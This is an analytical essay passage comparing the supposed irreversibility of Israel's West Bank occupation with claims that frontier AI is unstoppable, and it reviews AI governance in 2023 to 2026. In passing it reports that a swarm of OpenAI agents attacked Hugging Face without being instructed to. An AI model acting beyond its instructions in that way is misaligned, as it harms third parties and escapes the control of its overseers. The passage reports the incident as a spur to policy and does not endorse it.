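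Indonesia's occupation of East Timor ended quickly. A financial crisis helped end President Suharto's long rule in 1998, and his successor, B. J. Habibie, unexpectedly offered the East Timorese a vote. In August 1999 about 78% rejected autonomy within Indonesia, which opened the way to independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people and burned much of the territory before international troops arrived. East Timor became independent in 2002 after a period of UN administration. There was little sign of this in East Timor in 1996, because the decisive change happened in Jakarta. In both France and Indonesia, a ruler or a system of government fell before the state withdrew.

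The Jadaliyya essay also argues that, short of extermination, "politics trumps facts on the ground virtually without exception". That goes too far, since Israel kept Galilee, which is Lustick's own example, and nobody expects the United States to return Texas to Mexico. The withdrawals refute the claim that an entrenched occupation can never end, but they don't show how often one does.

### After 100,000

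The West Bank's settler population passed 100,000 in the early 1990s, several years later than Benvenisti first forecast but close to the 1990 date he gave in 1985. Michael Lynk's *The Broken Clock* puts the population at 281,000 in 2009 and 503,000 in 2023, with another 233,000 Israelis in East Jerusalem. Lynk, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, is strongly critical of Israel.

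The warnings continued. In January 2009 the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that it was "now five minutes to midnight" for a two-state solution, meaning a Palestinian state beside Israel. In April 2013 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said it had two years at most. In April 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said it was "near the point of no return". By then the West Bank had more than twenty times as many settlers as when Benvenisti first used the image of the clock.

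People with opposite aims can agree that an occupation is irreversible. Inbar, a supporter of partition, noted in 2013 that the Israeli radical left and the religious right had both adopted Benvenisti's doctrine. Both opposed partition on principle but preferred to call it unfeasible. Dani Dayan, a former settler leader, had described the settlements as an "irreversible fact".

Inbar replied that the settlements depended on public money. Their built-up areas covered only about 1% of the West Bank, and more than two-thirds of the settlers worked inside Israel's pre-1967 border. He argued that if a government cut the subsidies, many settlers would leave without soldiers having to remove them. This is plausible for people who came for cheap housing but much less so for religious settlers. The Forward quotes an estimate by Hagit Ofran of the campaign group Peace Now that even if Israel kept many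 settlements in a land swap, as many as 150,000 people might have to move, almost 18 times the number it removed from Gaza.

Lustick himself changed his mind about the prospects for dividing the land. His 2019 book *Paradigm Lost* argues that further attempts at division will fail, as would negotiations to create a single state, according to Penn Press' *The two-state solution is doomed; the one-state reality is here to stay*. *A Post-Zionist Perspective on the Death of the Two-State Solution* (Sharvit Baruch, 2021) explains that he thinks a single state already exists in practice, and that people should work on equality between the Jews and Arabs who live under it. The main causes he gives are political or cultural, and do not include the number of settlers. An academic discussion, *Book forum Ian S Lustick Paradigm Lost*, lists them as a flaw in Israel's strategy towards the Arabs, the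 influence of the Holocaust on how people view Israel's situation, and the pro-Israel lobby in the United States.

As of February 2026, Israel had not formally annexed the West Bank outside East Jerusalem. Lynk reports that Israel's security cabinet had just removed restrictions on land purchases by Jewish Israelis and extended Israeli enforcement into areas where the Palestinian Authority has some powers. One minister said the measures would prevent a Palestinian state. The International Court of Justice advised in 2024 that the occupation was unlawful and should end, a view Israel disputes. France, the United Kingdom and other countries recognised a Palestinian state in 2025, and many governments still officially supported a two-state solution.

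### False, premature or right?

The short deadlines of 1983 were wrong by any ordinary standard, because Israelis were still arguing about withdrawal after seven weeks, two months and three years had passed. The forecast of 100,000 settlers by 1985 was also wrong, though people who warned of rapid growth were right that the number would rise.

The claim that no Israeli government could give up the West Bank once 100,000 settlers lived there is harder to judge, because it has never been fully tested. Israeli prime ministers still offered the Palestinians a state in most of the territory in 2000 and 2008, when there were far more settlers than that. But the talks failed, for reasons the two sides still dispute, and nobody knows whether either prime minister could have carried out his offer.

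Benvenisti's broader expectation, that Israel would remain in control, has been right for more than forty years, and people who called him a defeatist should acknowledge that. It does not establish that withdrawal was impossible in 1984, because a state may keep a territory it could have left. In a talk on his book at UCLA, Lustick put the chance that the Oslo peace process of the 1990s could have succeeded at about 30%, and he blamed Israeli governments for not taking the necessary risks in time. If that estimate is roughly right, Benvenisti's announcement was premature by at least a decade, and a government that believed him would have given up a substantial chance of an agreement.

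Lustick's 1985 and 2019 judgements are therefore compatible. He did make one bolder prediction in 1985, that supporters of annexation would eventually lose a struggle over withdrawal unless the question left the agenda. They lost over Gaza but have not lost over the West Bank as a whole.

It is uncertain how much the claim of irreversibility helped to make itself true. Inbar warned that if Benvenisti's prophecy came true, it would be because the Israelis who supported partition had given up. Support for a Palestinian state among Jewish Israelis has since fallen a long way, but the Hamas attack of October 2023 and years of failed talks are at least as likely to be the cause as the belief that the occupation was irreversible. Discouragement alone also doesn't explain the early history well. Settlement slowed sharply in 1984 and 1985, just after the worst of the despair, because Likud had to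 share power and the government ran short of money.

Lynk blames the opposite message, that there was still just enough time. He argues that repeating it let Western governments keep supporting a Palestinian state in principle without putting serious pressure on Israel. In 2024 an interviewer asked Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, whether the two-state solution was dead, and he answered that "it cannot be dead". Such a statement is as hard to refute as a claim that partition is impossible, and it gives a government just as little reason to act. Lynk doesn't show that these governments would have applied more pressure if they had been more pessimistic, and some might have accepted the settlements instead. But a warning that the last chance is about to disappear loses its force when officials repeat it for forty years without saying what they will do if that chance is lost.

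## Where the comparison with occupation fails

People who called Israel's hold on the West Bank irreversible were predicting what one government would do. They disagreed about dates and settler numbers, but it was clear who would have to withdraw. A prediction that frontier AI is unstoppable covers several companies in at least two countries, along with developers who may not exist yet. This difference changes what would prove the claim wrong and what happens when people believe it.

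### Four features of an occupier

In this section, a "fixed occupying actor" is a government that outsiders can identify, that controls something with definite boundaries, that could end that control by its own decision, and that no other occupier would replace if it left. The Red Cross (ICRC) overview *Contemporary challenges to IHL* quotes a 1907 legal definition that includes the actor and the boundary. Territory is occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", and the occupation extends only as far as that authority does.

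Some occupations don't fit the four features. Ferraro, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, discusses occupation by proxy and by multinational forces, and notes that the law has no clear-cut test for when an occupation ends. If three allies jointly occupy a country, one can withdraw without ending the occupation. The four features describe a simpler case, which French Algeria and East Timor both resemble.

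Israel's position in the West Bank resembles it too, with one reservation. Hamas seized Gaza two years after Israeli soldiers left, and many Israelis expect something similar if they leave the West Bank. This is a serious security argument for staying, but Israel could still leave, and rule by Hamas would not be another foreign occupation.

Leading AI developers are as easy to identify as an occupying army. They advertise, and a newcomer would need so many chips to join them that others would notice.

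Boundaries are harder to find in AI development than in occupied territory because, although a data centre has a fence, the methods for training a model have no physical boundary. Two companies can also use the same training method at the same time, whereas only one army can hold a hill.

A company can end its own work. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Anthropic disabled its most capable models for everyone when the US government made it suspend them. But no company can end frontier development, because its competitors are only months behind and would carry on. This is the clearest difference from an occupation, where no other power replaces the one that withdraws.

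### "We will not leave" and "someone else will"

In the spring of 1981, Lustick records, Menachem Begin swore at a rally in the West Bank that while he was prime minister "we will not leave any part of Judea, Samaria, the Gaza Strip" or the Golan Heights. The oath left out Sinai, which Begin evacuated the next year. Begin was making a promise about his own conduct, so people could judge whether it would hold by studying him, his party and the next election.

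An AI executive who says that someone else will build the next model has promised nothing, and may wish the statement were false. To test it, an outsider must find out whether rivals have the chips, the money and the intention to continue, and rivals keep some of this secret. The statement also shifts responsibility to those rivals, whereas Begin couldn't have said that he would leave the West Bank if another country weren't waiting to occupy it.

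### One party to move, or all of them

A coalition against an occupation puts pressure on one government. The coalition's members may lose some trade or an ally, but they don't have to give up their own territory. An AI coalition has to restrain every party able to build frontier models, and some of those parties have to be members. The United States and China would have to enforce limits on each other while obeying the limits themselves.

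Suppose that each capable party has a 70% chance of agreeing to stop, and that they decide independently. An occupation with one occupier then has a 70% chance of ending. If two parties must both agree, the chance is 49%, and if five must agree, it is 17%. Real governments don't decide independently, and a treaty exists largely to make one party's agreement depend on another's. That dependence can raise these chances a good deal, or lower them if one refusal leads to more. But the calculation shows why it matters whether stopping requires agreement from five companies or from two governments that can each bind their own companies.

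Discouragement also has different effects in the two cases. When Israeli doves gave up on politics in 1984, their movement lost their help, but the occupation didn't gain settlers, soldiers or money. A government that gives up on an AI treaty may decide that it had better compete, and if it has chips and researchers, it adds to the race. The claim that AI is unstoppable can therefore both deprive an AI coalition of a supporter and add a competitor, but only when a party able to build frontier models believes it. If a country with no AI industry believes it, the loss is much like that of an Israeli activist.

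### Building and copying

The Israeli officials who predicted 100,000 settlers also controlled much of the money for settling them. Yuval Neeman, the minister who chaired the government's committee on settlement, told party activists in January 1983 that within two years it would be physically impossible to tear off any part of the land, and promised to use his ministry's resources to bring this about. His forecast did not come true by that deadline, but he and his colleagues could at least try to make it true.

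An AI laboratory can ensure that a better model is built by building it, but it can't ensure in the same way that others would have built the model if it had stopped, because that depends on the others' capabilities. It can influence those capabilities, though. A laboratory that publishes its methods or its model's weights makes itself easier to replace, and one that boasts about its lead may persuade a rival to spend more. The laboratory would then have helped create the competitors it cites as its reason for continuing.

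Some past decisions about AI are also harder to reverse than an occupation, because model weights can be copied. When Israel left Sinai, Egypt got the whole territory back. A company that withdraws a model can't recall copies of its weights. This doesn't apply to the next model, which still has to be trained.

### The duty not to recognise

International law also gives opponents of an annexation some help. Article 41 of the UN's articles on state responsibility says that no state shall recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of the most basic norms, or help to maintain it (United Nations, *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*). The classic example of such a breach is the seizure of territory by force. The United States and most members of the League of Nations refused to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria in the early 1930s.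 In 1990 Iraq declared a "comprehensive and eternal merger" with Kuwait, and no state accepted it as legal.

An American-led army ended the merger after less than seven months, and Japan kept Manchuria until it lost the Second World War. Refusing recognition doesn't remove an occupier. Its effect is slower and harder to measure. It prevents the passage of time alone from settling the legal question, so a later government or court can return to it.

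In its opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2024) found by 11 votes to 4 that Israel must end its presence as rapidly as possible, and by 14 to 1 that it must stop new settlement and evacuate all settlers. It also found, by 12 to 3, that all states must refuse to recognise the situation as legal. Such opinions are not binding, as the United Nations (2024) noted when the court published this one. But the judges could easily identify which state had to end the occupation, whereas a court that wanted to end frontier AI development would have to address every company and government able to continue it.

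No rule of international law forbids training a powerful model, so other states have no unlawful act to refuse to recognise. Refusal would also achieve less than it does against occupation. A state that annexes territory wants others to accept its title to the land and oil, whereas a model works just as well without their approval.

The duty not to assist would be more useful. An AI treaty could forbid its members to sell chips or rent data centres to a developer that had broken the limits. Governments already restrict chip sales, but only as a policy they can change when it suits them. The treaty would probably also need exceptions. When the court told states not to recognise South Africa's rule over Namibia, it let them accept registrations of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring those would have hurt the inhabitants. A medicine designed with a forbidden model would raise a similar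 problem.

### How few actors are there?

AI development depends on few companies, countries and chip suppliers, so the contrast so far may make it sound more scattered than it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to roughly five million H100 chips. Epoch AI warns that its data don't cover every owner.

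The United States therefore has legal authority over the owners of most of the world's AI chips. Many frontier developers own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so a handful of chip owners could cut off their access.

ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has the four features to a greater degree than any AI developer. It is easy to find, its products are physical machines, it could stop selling them, and nobody else makes them. Schoemaker, who directs a research lab on digital governance in Geneva, counts this "genuine chokepoint" among Europe's few strong sources of leverage. But stopping sales would limit only the supply of new chips, while existing ones would keep working. A Dutch refusal to sell might also matter less as other countries learned to make the machines.

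Concentrated ownership doesn't prevent replacement, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably had under half. If OpenAI stopped, the companies that rent it chips could rent them to a competitor, and there is plenty of other compute that someone could use for frontier training.

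Even a small share of the world's chips can be enough to replace a leader that stops. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the largest American owners. If Google's five million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's supply, 5% is about a million. In principle, that is enough for ten training runs on the scale of Grok 4's in about five months, though Chinese companies need many of their chips for other work, the chips are not all in one place, and Huawei's may do less than their specifications suggest. But Epoch's figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

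### One company with all the chips

In the extreme case of concentration, one company would own every chip suitable for frontier training and the only factories that could make more. If it stopped, nobody could take over. The claim that AI is unstoppable would then mean that this company won't stop, or that its government won't make it stop, and a coalition would know exactly whom to pressure. The company could no longer justify continuing by pointing to competitors, though it would still have its profits as a reason, much as Begin had his beliefs.

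If the company rented its chips to fifty competing developers, each could truthfully say that another would do its work if it stopped. But the owner could still stop all fifty with one decision. How easily development can be stopped depends on how many people control something that every developer needs, and the number of developers can be a poor guide to that.

If someone then steals a finished model and publishes the weights, the company can no longer recall it, but nobody else can train a successor. If competitors can build their own chip factories, the owner's restraint lasts only until those factories open. The owner would have the position of an occupier at first and lose it over the following years.

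### An occupation with a second army waiting

In the opposite case, the occupier is still identifiable, the land has clear borders and the occupier is free to withdraw, but a rival army is at the border, ready to move in. This happened in Western Sahara, a Spanish colony that Morocco and Mauritania divided when Spain left in 1975–76. Polisario, a movement fighting for the territory's independence, attacked both countries. According to UCDP's *Mauritania*, an entry in a Swedish database of armed conflicts, Polisario concentrated on Mauritania because it was the weaker of the two, hoping to drive it out and then turn its full strength on Morocco.

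The first part of the plan worked. The war wrecked Mauritania's economy, and in July 1978 army officers overthrew the government. In an agreement on 5 August 1979, Mauritania gave up its claim and promised to withdraw. The Press' *Morocco troops pull out of Mauritania* (1979) reported that Morocco's pro-government newspapers had already been asserting a "pre-emptive right" to the area if Mauritania abandoned it. Morocco had 1,500 soldiers there and was sending 6,000 more from the Mauritanian capital. It occupied the area on 11 August, according to *Morocco Takes Over Entire Sahara* (1979).

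Mauritania withdrew completely, which was sensible for Mauritania because it ended a war the country couldn't sustain, but the withdrawal didn't free the territory. *Background*, by MINURSO, the UN mission in Western Sahara, says that the referendum planned for January 1992 on the territory's future has never taken place. A coalition that wanted to end the occupation in 1979 would have had to bind Morocco as well. A Mauritanian who said "if we leave, someone else will come" would have been right, because Morocco moved in within a week.

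The two kinds of claim therefore differ mainly in replacement, meaning whether another actor takes over when one stops. If another power would replace a departing occupier, the result is the AI version of the claim, even if everything else stays the same. If no one would replace a laboratory that stopped, the AI case would be very like the West Bank, even with fifty developers. Whether an actor can end control by its own decision also depends on replacement. Mauritania could end its own occupation but not the territory's, just as a laboratory can end its own research but not the race. Boundaries matter for a separate question, whether people can undo what they have already done. Identifiability makes little difference because both cases have it.

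If each government can control its own companies, AI today has two main actors, either of which could take over if the other stopped. That is closer to Western Sahara in 1979 than to the West Bank. The comparison is still imperfect because Morocco took over in six days, while an AI follower would need months, during which the leader could negotiate.

### Capital spending as facts on the ground

The money going into AI may partly make up for the lack of a single occupier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, and had spent more than $515 billion of that by October. Chatham House had cited an industry estimate that large cloud companies worldwide would spend $527 billion that year. Unlike the settlers, who arrived more slowly than Benvenisti forecast, these companies are spending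 faster than analysts expected.

Lustick held that facts on the ground can prevent a withdrawal only if they become organised interests with a sustained effect on elections and government decisions. AI spending is creating such interests. Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, so many lenders now have a stake in the industry's growth. The companies also have experience using money to gain political influence. Chatham House reports that digital firms' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

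Israel's government offered businesses that moved to the West Bank insurance against losses from a change in the territory's political status. A government that promised to compensate AI investors for losses from future limits on AI would constrain its successors in much the same way.

AI spending is still less durable than a settlement. A house in the West Bank can stand for generations, but chips become outdated in a few years, so the companies have to keep buying them, which they can do only while investors allow it. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had negative free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a positive $36.4 billion a year earlier. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value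 after announcing their results. Settlement in the West Bank slowed when the government ran short of money, and the same could happen to data centres, though it isn't happening yet. Bank of America thinks capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027.

Investors would also lose less from limits on development than settlers lose from an evacuation. A family in an evacuated town has to give up its house, whereas the owner of a data centre barred from training the next model can still use it to run existing ones, though perhaps for less profit than shareholders expected. Capital spending is good evidence that companies will fight strict limits. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if one company stopped, because the other companies' spending would let them replace it.

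### When the question leaves the agenda

The occupations still offer a useful test of whether a question has closed. Lustick thought that annexation would be complete only when Israelis stopped treating the territory's future as open to discussion. Strategists in Gush Emunim, the religious settler movement, had reached the same view, and by 1985 they were putting more effort into changing how Israelis thought than into building settlements. They preferred religious and historical arguments to security arguments because changed circumstances could refute the latter.

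In April 1982 Shmuel Toledano, a former adviser on Arab affairs to Israeli prime ministers, predicted that within a few years a proposal to give up any of the territory would sound like a proposal to give up Galilee. This was a better kind of forecast than one about the number of settlers, because it concerned what politicians would be willing to say, but it was wrong. Eleven years later Israel signed the first Oslo agreement with the PLO.

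For AI, the equivalent would be a time when no ambitious politician proposed limits on development. Muhammad Amir comes close to saying that this time has arrived when he writes that markets, militaries and the spread of knowledge "have largely settled whether the race continues". He may be right about the incentives, but politicians are still discussing the question. A senator and a representative have proposed banning superintelligence, and the head of a leading AI company has asked for rules to slow his own industry down. A government that adopted such rules would risk lawsuits, falling share prices and angry voters, but there is little sign that it would risk a mutiny. In Lustick's terms, AI is still short of the institutional threshold.

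People can also stop asking a question that no one has declared closed. Schoemaker describes how, within two weeks in July 2026, smaller states heard competing offers of AI governance from the UN, China, and the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a standards body anchored in the United States. He argues that talk of inevitability narrows these states' options to a choice of bloc and implies that they have no other influence. He is mainly concerned with access to AI, but debate about limiting AI could narrow in the same way. Officials who spend their time deciding which bloc to join may never ask whether the blocs should slow down.

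Lustick needed to follow the politics of only one country, but a mutual limit on AI has to remain under consideration in both Washington and Beijing. If Chinese leaders stopped considering it, American officials could say with some justification that China would keep developing AI even if the United States stopped, however many Americans still wanted a limit. Chinese officials could make the same argument if American leaders stopped considering it.

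## What happened in AI policy from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two signatories, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified that July before a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that some experts wanted a pause but added, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI to the Gold Rush, when everyone was after gold and there were few law enforcers.

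### The genie in the Senate

Rachel Leach discusses this remark in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. The subcommittee held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted what people said into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

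Leach illustrates the second idea with quotes from Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, who said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker, who said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". She presents inevitability as something senators took from the industry. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, four months before Dally spoke at the third. Booker may have heard the phrase from a lobbyist or may just have known the cliché.

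Leach did the coding alone and gives examples rather than counts, so her study doesn't show how often anyone called AI inevitable or how many senators disagreed. It also doesn't test whether the belief changed what any senator did.

She argues that neither Blumenthal nor OpenAI's Sam Altman was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. The record is more mixed, since at the first hearing Altman recommended a federal agency to license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme of their own. Congress enacted neither. Blumenthal's disbelief in a pause didn't stop him from backing a fairly strict rule, though it may explain why he didn't also propose a pause.

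### From "others will do it" to "we must slow"

In 2026, some of the most prominent people who had claimed that frontier AI could not be stopped changed their minds, at least in part. If such claims had been holding a governance coalition back, it should have grown after that.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei was still arguing, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially was untenable. If one company stopped, he wrote, others would build it almost as quickly, and if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought democracies could slow down slightly by denying China chips and using some of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

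In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi objected that Amodei's essay committed Anthropic to racing and ruled out trying to do much else. He also quoted Amodei's remark that belief in inevitable doom is "self-fulfilling". Amodei didn't consider whether his own forecast that others would go ahead regardless might also be self-fulfilling.

The following month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself. Under the version that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This made the replaceability claim part of company policy, but Anthropic was also competing for customers and might have wanted to drop the pledge anyway.

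In a May paper, Anthropic urged the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by preventing "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and the evasion of chip controls. On 4 June the company published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might design and train its own successors within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic asked the world's leading laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research.

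Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That may be right, but a treaty with a minimum-participation clause also depends on others joining. The main fault in Anthropic's offer was that nobody could check whether rivals had complied.

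Amodei turned towards regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also published in June. He said the milder measures he had supported earlier had felt like all that was possible. This is unusually direct testimony that beliefs about what is feasible can limit what someone asks for, although he had reasons to present his earlier caution as realism.

In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but doesn't call for a slowdown. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together.

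The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief AI scientist among the signatories. The signatories disagreed about what they were supporting. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. Because the statement called for developing tools, it could win support from people who would have disagreed about whether to use them.

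Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further in September, saying that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those countries' governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the agreement between companies would need an exemption from US antitrust law. It adds that Amodei described a speed limit on self-improving AI as only just possible and compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles.

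He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Neither reason is about whether rivals would cooperate. He also wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That objection is about whether a pause would have been useful, while his January argument was that slowing AI was untenable.

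### How companies and governments replied

Leaders of several companies responded quickly. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. But *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted the call for a slowdown.

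President Trump rejected it. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his refusal to fear of losing ground to China.

The Chinese government was no more receptive. Its foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The Brussels Times points out that Amodei combined pacing with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, both meant to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the proposal would leave China permanently behind.

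The Brussels Times adds that China is narrowing the gap in models and building power stations much faster than the United States. A slowdown would therefore limit China just as its advantages were starting to matter. If Chinese leaders see things this way, they might refuse a limit even if they were sure the Americans would keep it. The United States would then have to offer better terms, not just persuade them that cooperation is possible.

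### An accord that everyone could sign

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four commitments: internal controls on each model, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the work. Trump called the document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

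The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, which probably explains how Zuckerberg and Huang could sign alongside Amodei two weeks after resisting his proposal. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord lets each company work with its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

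Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but didn't sign. Both companies rent computing power to AI developers, so a coalition would need their cooperation, or a law that bound them, to enforce limits.

The accord may still lead to stronger measures. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei later cited the accord as support for his plan to embed evaluators across the industry. The accord could equally give legislators a reason to wait, since companies can now say they have already agreed to audits.

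Trump and Xi had met in Washington a few days earlier. They agreed on an emergency channel for AI incidents and a further meeting within two months, but Xi did not agree to slow AI development. These agreements and their November understanding on military AI moved both governments towards managing accidents, but neither accepted a limit on its own progress.

### What the companies did on their own

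In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said this had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, which is the difficulty in an assurance game.

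OpenAI responded by publishing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company considers its closest equivalent to a model's IQ. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company hopes that common standards will keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones. The figure gives rivals some information about how fast OpenAI is moving, but they have to trust OpenAI to report it honestly.

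On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him calling the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if Anthropic's nearest competitor kept working, the delay would hold back the frontier by less than six weeks unless Anthropic's lead was at least that long.

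The AP report also describes a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff, and they estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of work sets the company back about as far as losing twelve weeks would have a year ago. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

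Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, since nobody else saw the original schedule. The blog post also reports that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October filing for a stock market listing. The disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences, but it also means the November announcement contained less news than the headlines suggested.

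Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, so its voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals were bound too. A critic could call that hypocrisy, but a company that preferred mutual restraint and feared being overtaken would also behave this way. Amodei says the only way to get widespread compliance is to put the rules into law.

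The companies have only partly kept their promise of embedded evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are not giving outsiders the full access of an employee, because they also want to protect trade secrets. If the companies are falling short on the easiest of Amodei's three steps, the other two will probably need a regulator with the power to enforce them.

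### Safety incidents

By early December 2026, the companies had moved quickly on evaluators, audits and short delays, but no company or government had accepted a binding limit on the pace of frontier development. Other events that year could explain both why the companies moved and why they went no further.

The attack on Hugging Face gave Amodei one of his two stated reasons for wanting to slow down. It also seems to have influenced the White House accord, whose signatories promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But the attack happened in July, so it can't explain why Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, and it didn't persuade Trump, Xi, Zuckerberg or Huang to support one.

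The industry was already behaving more cautiously before the September essay. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies seemed to have more or less paused without a formal agreement, and that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. If the caution came first, the change in what executives said may have resulted from the same events that prompted it, rather than causing what followed.

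### Commercial interest

A slowdown could also suit the leading companies. The Brussels Times wrote that one that bound China as well "would freeze the race while the American lead still exists". American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, has fallen from about 70% to about 30% in a year as users turn to cheaper Chinese models.

Anthropic's stock market plans also attracted suspicion. Fudan University observed that the company had reportedly filed for a listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June call for a slowdown. After the listing in November, its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't see the delay as a cost, but acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

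In October 2025, before the listing, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would favour itself. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Amodei and his colleagues were sincere.

Commercial interest explains the September replies fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and supported pacing, Meta was behind and didn't, and Nvidia earns more when everyone buys more chips. Musk fits this pattern less well, since xAI was also behind and he supported Amodei, though he had warned about AI for years. Commercial interest also less easily explains why employees of companies in very different positions signed the July statement. Many of them own shares, which could lose value under a rule that slowed their employer. The commercial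 interests and the fears about AI could both be real, and a coalition may need both, as it did with DuPont and CFCs.

### Elections and data centres

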